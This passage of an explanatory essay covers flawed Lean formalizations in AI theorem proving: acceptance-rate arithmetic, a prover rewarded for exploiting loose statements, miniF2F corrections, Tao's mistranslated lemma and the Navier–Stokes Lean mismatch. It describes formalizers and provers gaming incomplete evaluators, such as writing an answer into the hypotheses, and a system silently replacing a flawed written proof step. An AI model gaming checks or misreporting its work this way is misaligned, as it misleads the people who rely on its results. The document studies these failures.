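In *Rate or Fate?*, wrong answers take over when J′, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus that for wrong ones, is negative. If each translation is treated as an answer, Xu and colleagues' judge gives a J′ of 0.994 − 0.733 = 0.26 on ProofNet, so the formalizer should improve. If a translation must also be proved, with the same invented pass rates of 30% for faithful translations and 90% for unfaithful ones, J′ becomes 0.298 − 0.660 = −0.36. Adding a perfectly reliable proof check would then make the reward worse, because unfaithful translations pass it more often. On miniF2F,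 where the judge rejects most unfaithful translations, J′ would stay positive at about 0.20.

### Using a prover to catch bad translations

Developers can also find loose statements by using a prover's ability to exploit them. The Gobble-Prover models of Lin, Zhang and colleagues do this for problems with a single correct answer. They receive a Lean statement with the answer left blank and several candidate answers, then list the candidates that their proof can establish. If Lean accepts two different answers, such as 3 and 6 in the earlier candy problem, the statement must be unfaithful.

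During reinforcement learning, a proof that establishes one answer earns 1 point and a proof that works for two or more earns 2, which deliberately rewards the prover for exploiting loose statements. In one comparison, Gobble-Prover, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, flagged 2.7% of the test statements. Leanstral 1.5, a 119-billion-parameter prover with no training for this task, flagged 1.9%. The model that Gobble-Prover started from flagged only 0.7%, partly because it often rewrote the statement. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a prover to find loose statements, at least when it is explicitly rewarded for doing so.

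Together, two Gobble-Provers flagged 5.4% of the problems translated by open formalizers, as noted earlier, but only 1.8% of those translated by GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger general model. Lin, Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to judge 225 flagged translations by the open formalizers. Both models agreed that 187 (83.1%) were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. When told that Lean had accepted two different answers, they changed their verdicts on all 17. The test can therefore catch errors that language-model judges miss.

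It still misses some errors, and it doesn't apply to problems that ask only for a proof. If developers used it to reward a formalizer, the formalizer could exploit the missed errors, as with any other incomplete evaluator. For the candy problem, the formalizer could write the answer 3 into the hypotheses. Lean would then accept only 3 as the answer, and the proof would need no arithmetic.

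## How would harm show up in benchmarks and in use?

A prover that had learned to exploit flawed statements could still do well on a benchmark, because benchmarks contain flawed statements too. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's statements are vacuous or weakened, and the rest are faithful to the intended problems. Prover A proves 60% of the faithful statements and 50% of the flawed ones, for a score of 59%. Prover B proves 57% of the faithful statements and 95% of the flawed ones, for a score of 60.8%. B would rank first, although A is better at the intended problems.

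### What correcting miniF2F changed

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared all 488 Lean statements in miniF2F with the English problems and corrected more than 300 of them. Sixteen of the original statements were unprovable, including 13 of the 244 test problems. One of the sixteen assumes ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version writes the cube root as r^(1/3), and Lean's power function gives (−8)^(1/3) = 1 instead of −2. Some negative r therefore satisfies the assumption, but r³ + 1/r³ is then negative, not 5778.

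Thirteen of the test's 244 problems were unprovable, so the highest possible score was 231, or 94.7%. AlphaProof's best score of 99.6% was possible only because its developers had corrected the benchmark first.

Other errors made problems too easy. One problem is to find the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + AC when A, M and C are non-negative integers that add up to 12. The answer is 112, reached when A = M = C = 4. The Lean version requires only a proof that the expression is at most 112, which doesn't establish the maximum, since the expression is also at most 200. The prover never has to show that any values of A, M and C reach 112.

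The table shows how five provers did on the test problems before and after correction, with 32 attempts per problem. The last two columns cover 45 test problems that Ospanov and colleagues classed as excessively simplified.

| Prover | All test problems, original | All test problems, corrected | Solved of the 45, original | Solved of the 45, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 21 | 10 |
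| Goedel-Prover | 58.2% | 48.4% | 33 | 13 |
| Kimina-Prover (7B) | 65.2% | 59.0% | 33 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | 73.4% | 68.1% | 37 | 27 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 42 | 36 |

Every score fell after the correction, but the ranking stayed the same. The simplified problems had hidden a large difference between Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover. Each solved 33 of the 45 simplified problems, but Goedel-Prover solved only 13 of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover only 24.

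This doesn't show that Goedel-Prover had been exploiting flaws, because the corrected problems are harder and may also need longer proofs. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2025) reports that Goedel-Prover could write proofs of only up to about ten lines, while Kimina-Prover could write proofs of a few hundred.

Developers often train on the validation half of miniF2F, so results on it give a hint about the effect of flawed training statements. Yousefzadeh and Cao report that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 was trained on it. The prover solved 26 of the 36 excessively simplified validation problems but only 7 after correction, a drop of 53 percentage points, compared with 24 points on the 45 test problems. It may have learned the flawed versions specifically. But all five provers lost more on validation than on test problems, so the corrections may just have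 added more difficulty to the validation problems.

Errors that make problems impossible lower a prover's score and errors that make them easier raise it, so the two can partly cancel out. After Ospanov and colleagues repaired the 13 unprovable test problems, the five provers solved between four and eight of them. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements from four datasets, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from solving none to solving three, and Kimina-Prover-8B from none to two. But repairing weakened statements in ProofNet lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested.

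When scores are low, a single error can change who leads. *Goedel-Prover* withdrew a misformalized PutnamBench problem, which reduced its total from eight to seven and tied it with the previous leader, ABEL. Goedel-Prover still took first place, with 512 attempts per problem to ABEL's 596.

Corrected benchmarks need checking as well. In one multiple-choice problem printed by Ospanov and colleagues, the English options include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, while the corrected Lean version lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The right answer, 2, appears in both lists, so the statement is still provable and proving it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

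A corrected benchmark could still help detect harm from training. In the controlled experiments proposed earlier, researchers could test each prover on the original and corrected versions of the same problems. If flawed statements teach a prover to exploit flaws, the prover trained on them should have a larger drop in score on the corrected versions than one trained without them. The published comparison can't show this, because its five provers differ in many other ways.

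### A 97% score that people put at 67%

Developers who want to remove bad translations usually rely on automatic judges, whose scores can be badly wrong. Herald's developers reported that their formalizer translated 97% of miniF2F correctly. They had used one language model to translate each Lean statement back into English and another to compare the result with the original problem. Yousefzadeh and Cao reproduced the 97% with the same method but found only 67% correct when they checked the translations by hand. Ospanov and colleagues report 62.7% for the test problems and 69.7% for the validation problems. Their paper shares an author with Yousefzadeh and Cao's, so the two checks are probably not independent.

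The automatic score and the human review are also not quite comparable. Herald produced up to 128 translations of each problem. The automatic score apparently counted a problem as correct if any of them passed, while the human reviewers in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* checked only the first one that compiled.

Sampling this many translations can make even a fairly accurate judge unreliable. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 3% of unfaithful translations, and its mistakes are independent. If all 128 translations of a problem are unfaithful, the chance that the judge will accept at least one is 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98%. A developer who keeps generating translations until one passes therefore needs a judge that very rarely accepts an unfaithful one. With only one translation per problem, however, the automatic judge was too strict. It accepted 49.6% of Herald's translations of the test problems,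 while people accepted 55.3%. For Kimina's formalizer, the figures were 58.6% and 88.1%.

The same problem can inflate the score of a system that starts from problems in English. When Kimina's formalizer translated the original test problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 proved the results, the two together succeeded on 77.5% of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues then removed credit for problems that had become too simple in translation, as a competition judge would, and the score fell to 49.2%. On the corrected benchmark, the same change lowered the score only from 74.2% to 69.7%.

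### A lemma that AlphaProof proved quickly

Mistranslations also reach working mathematicians. In January 2026, Terence Tao described one in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, a post to collaborators who were formalizing results related to the prime number theorem. The project needed an inequality, which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had translated into Lean. AlphaProof proved the Lean version very quickly. Another contributor then pointed out that it used natural-number division in several places where it needed real-number division.

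Natural-number division in Lean drops the remainder, so 3/2 equals 1 and n^(3/2) becomes n. For n = 100, the intended value is 1,000 but Lean's is 100. Lean's value is too small by a factor of √n, which grows without limit.

This kind of error can make an inequality easier or harder to prove. Proving that a quantity is at least n is easier than proving that it is at least n^(3/2), but proving that it is at most n is harder than proving that it is at most n^(3/2). AlphaProof proved the altered inequality, but not the one the project needed. Tao approved a repair that removed the proof and opened a new task for the intended inequality.

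Tao said the mistake was probably his own, since he hadn't reviewed Copilot's translation carefully enough. The translation had passed Lean's type check and looked right. He also observed that AI tools, unlike people formalizing a proof, may not detect that a lemma is suspiciously easy or oddly stated. A person who expected a hard inequality and proved it in minutes might reread the statement.

Better training statements might not have helped AlphaProof here, because its network never sees the text a lemma came from. At most, it could have flagged the unusual exponent or the surprisingly short search, but nobody had asked it to do either.

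Tao considered the error a minor delay and expected that it would have been found later anyway. A later step in the project would have needed the inequality with the real n^(3/2), and Lean would have rejected the flawed lemma in its place. He added that this check works only if the final theorems are stated correctly.

According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than Paul Erdős had intended. No later theorem depended on the statement, so the error went undetected until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

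Most training statements are in the same position, because nobody uses them to prove anything else. Training lacks the check that Tao relied on, a later step that fails, so a flawed lemma that would briefly delay a mathematical project can stay in a training set indefinitely.

### Two different proofs of the Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal AI system had proved that solutions to these equations can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean version doesn't match the written proof.

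The reported mismatches are in intermediate steps, not in the final theorem. One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of the derivatives of a given function F. The written version uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean version uses m + 5. Both arguments break F into waves of different frequencies and sum over them. Solving the equation loses one power of decay, so the terms of the sum shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency with four extra derivatives, and like the inverse fourth power with five. In two dimensions, the sum converges for any inverse power above the second. The Lean version therefore requires more derivatives than the argument needs and proves a weaker bound.

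A second mismatch is in a bound on a pressure term. The written bound depends on one local measure of the velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly the velocity changes in space. The Lean proof uses a substantially different argument to reach its bound, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean check therefore gives good reason to believe the theorem but doesn't confirm each step of the written proof.

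Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to how an AI system searches for a Lean proof. The system uses the written argument as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. If a written step is wrong or awkward to formalize, replacing it with one that works counts as success. The researchers demonstrated this by asking GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The flawed proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors.

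### Proving a statement and noticing that it is wrong

A system can be very good at proving statements without warning that one of them is wrong. AlphaProof proved Tao's lemma without comparing it with the source, and OpenAI's system produced a Lean proof of a famous theorem that differed from the accompanying paper. Neither case shows that misformalized training data caused the failure, because Tao's lemma was already wrong when AlphaProof received it, and the Navier–Stokes study doesn't examine how OpenAI trained its system.

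The study does show that a model can find such mismatches when asked. GPT-6 Astra identified both Navier–Stokes discrepancies in a little over three minutes each. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team had needed two weeks of detailed checking and that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy. But the prompts made the task much easier because they identified the lemma and the bound and included the researchers' suspicion of a mistranslation.

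Some provers look for errors in a statement without being specifically prompted to, but mainly when a proof attempt fails. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. When one of its provers gets stuck, it reports why and supplies a counterexample if the statement appears false. A coordinating model can then correct a false lemma, or the system can return a checked disproof of the original target. When a prover succeeds, the system accepts the proof without further deliberation, so it can miss a statement that is true but far too easy.

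People can miss loophole proofs too. Yousefzadeh and Cao note that DeepSeek-Prover's developers showcased a proof of a shortlisted IMO problem that worked only because the Lean statement included a false assumption. Yousefzadeh and Cao recommend that developers report proof lengths and how many benchmark problems Lean's automatic tactics can solve alone. These figures would help reviewers find suspiciously easy problems, although some faithful problems also have one-line proofs.

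To find out whether flawed training statements make a prover worse at noticing errors, developers would have to measure that ability separately from its proof score. They could show it English problems paired with Lean versions, some of them wrong, and count how often it reports a real mismatch and how often it raises a false alarm. They could then repeat the test after training on flawed statements, and again after training on faithful ones, to see whether the flawed statements made a difference. Training on flawed statements could also make a prover better at noticing errors, since Gobble-Prover became better at exposing loose statements when its developers rewarded it for doing so.
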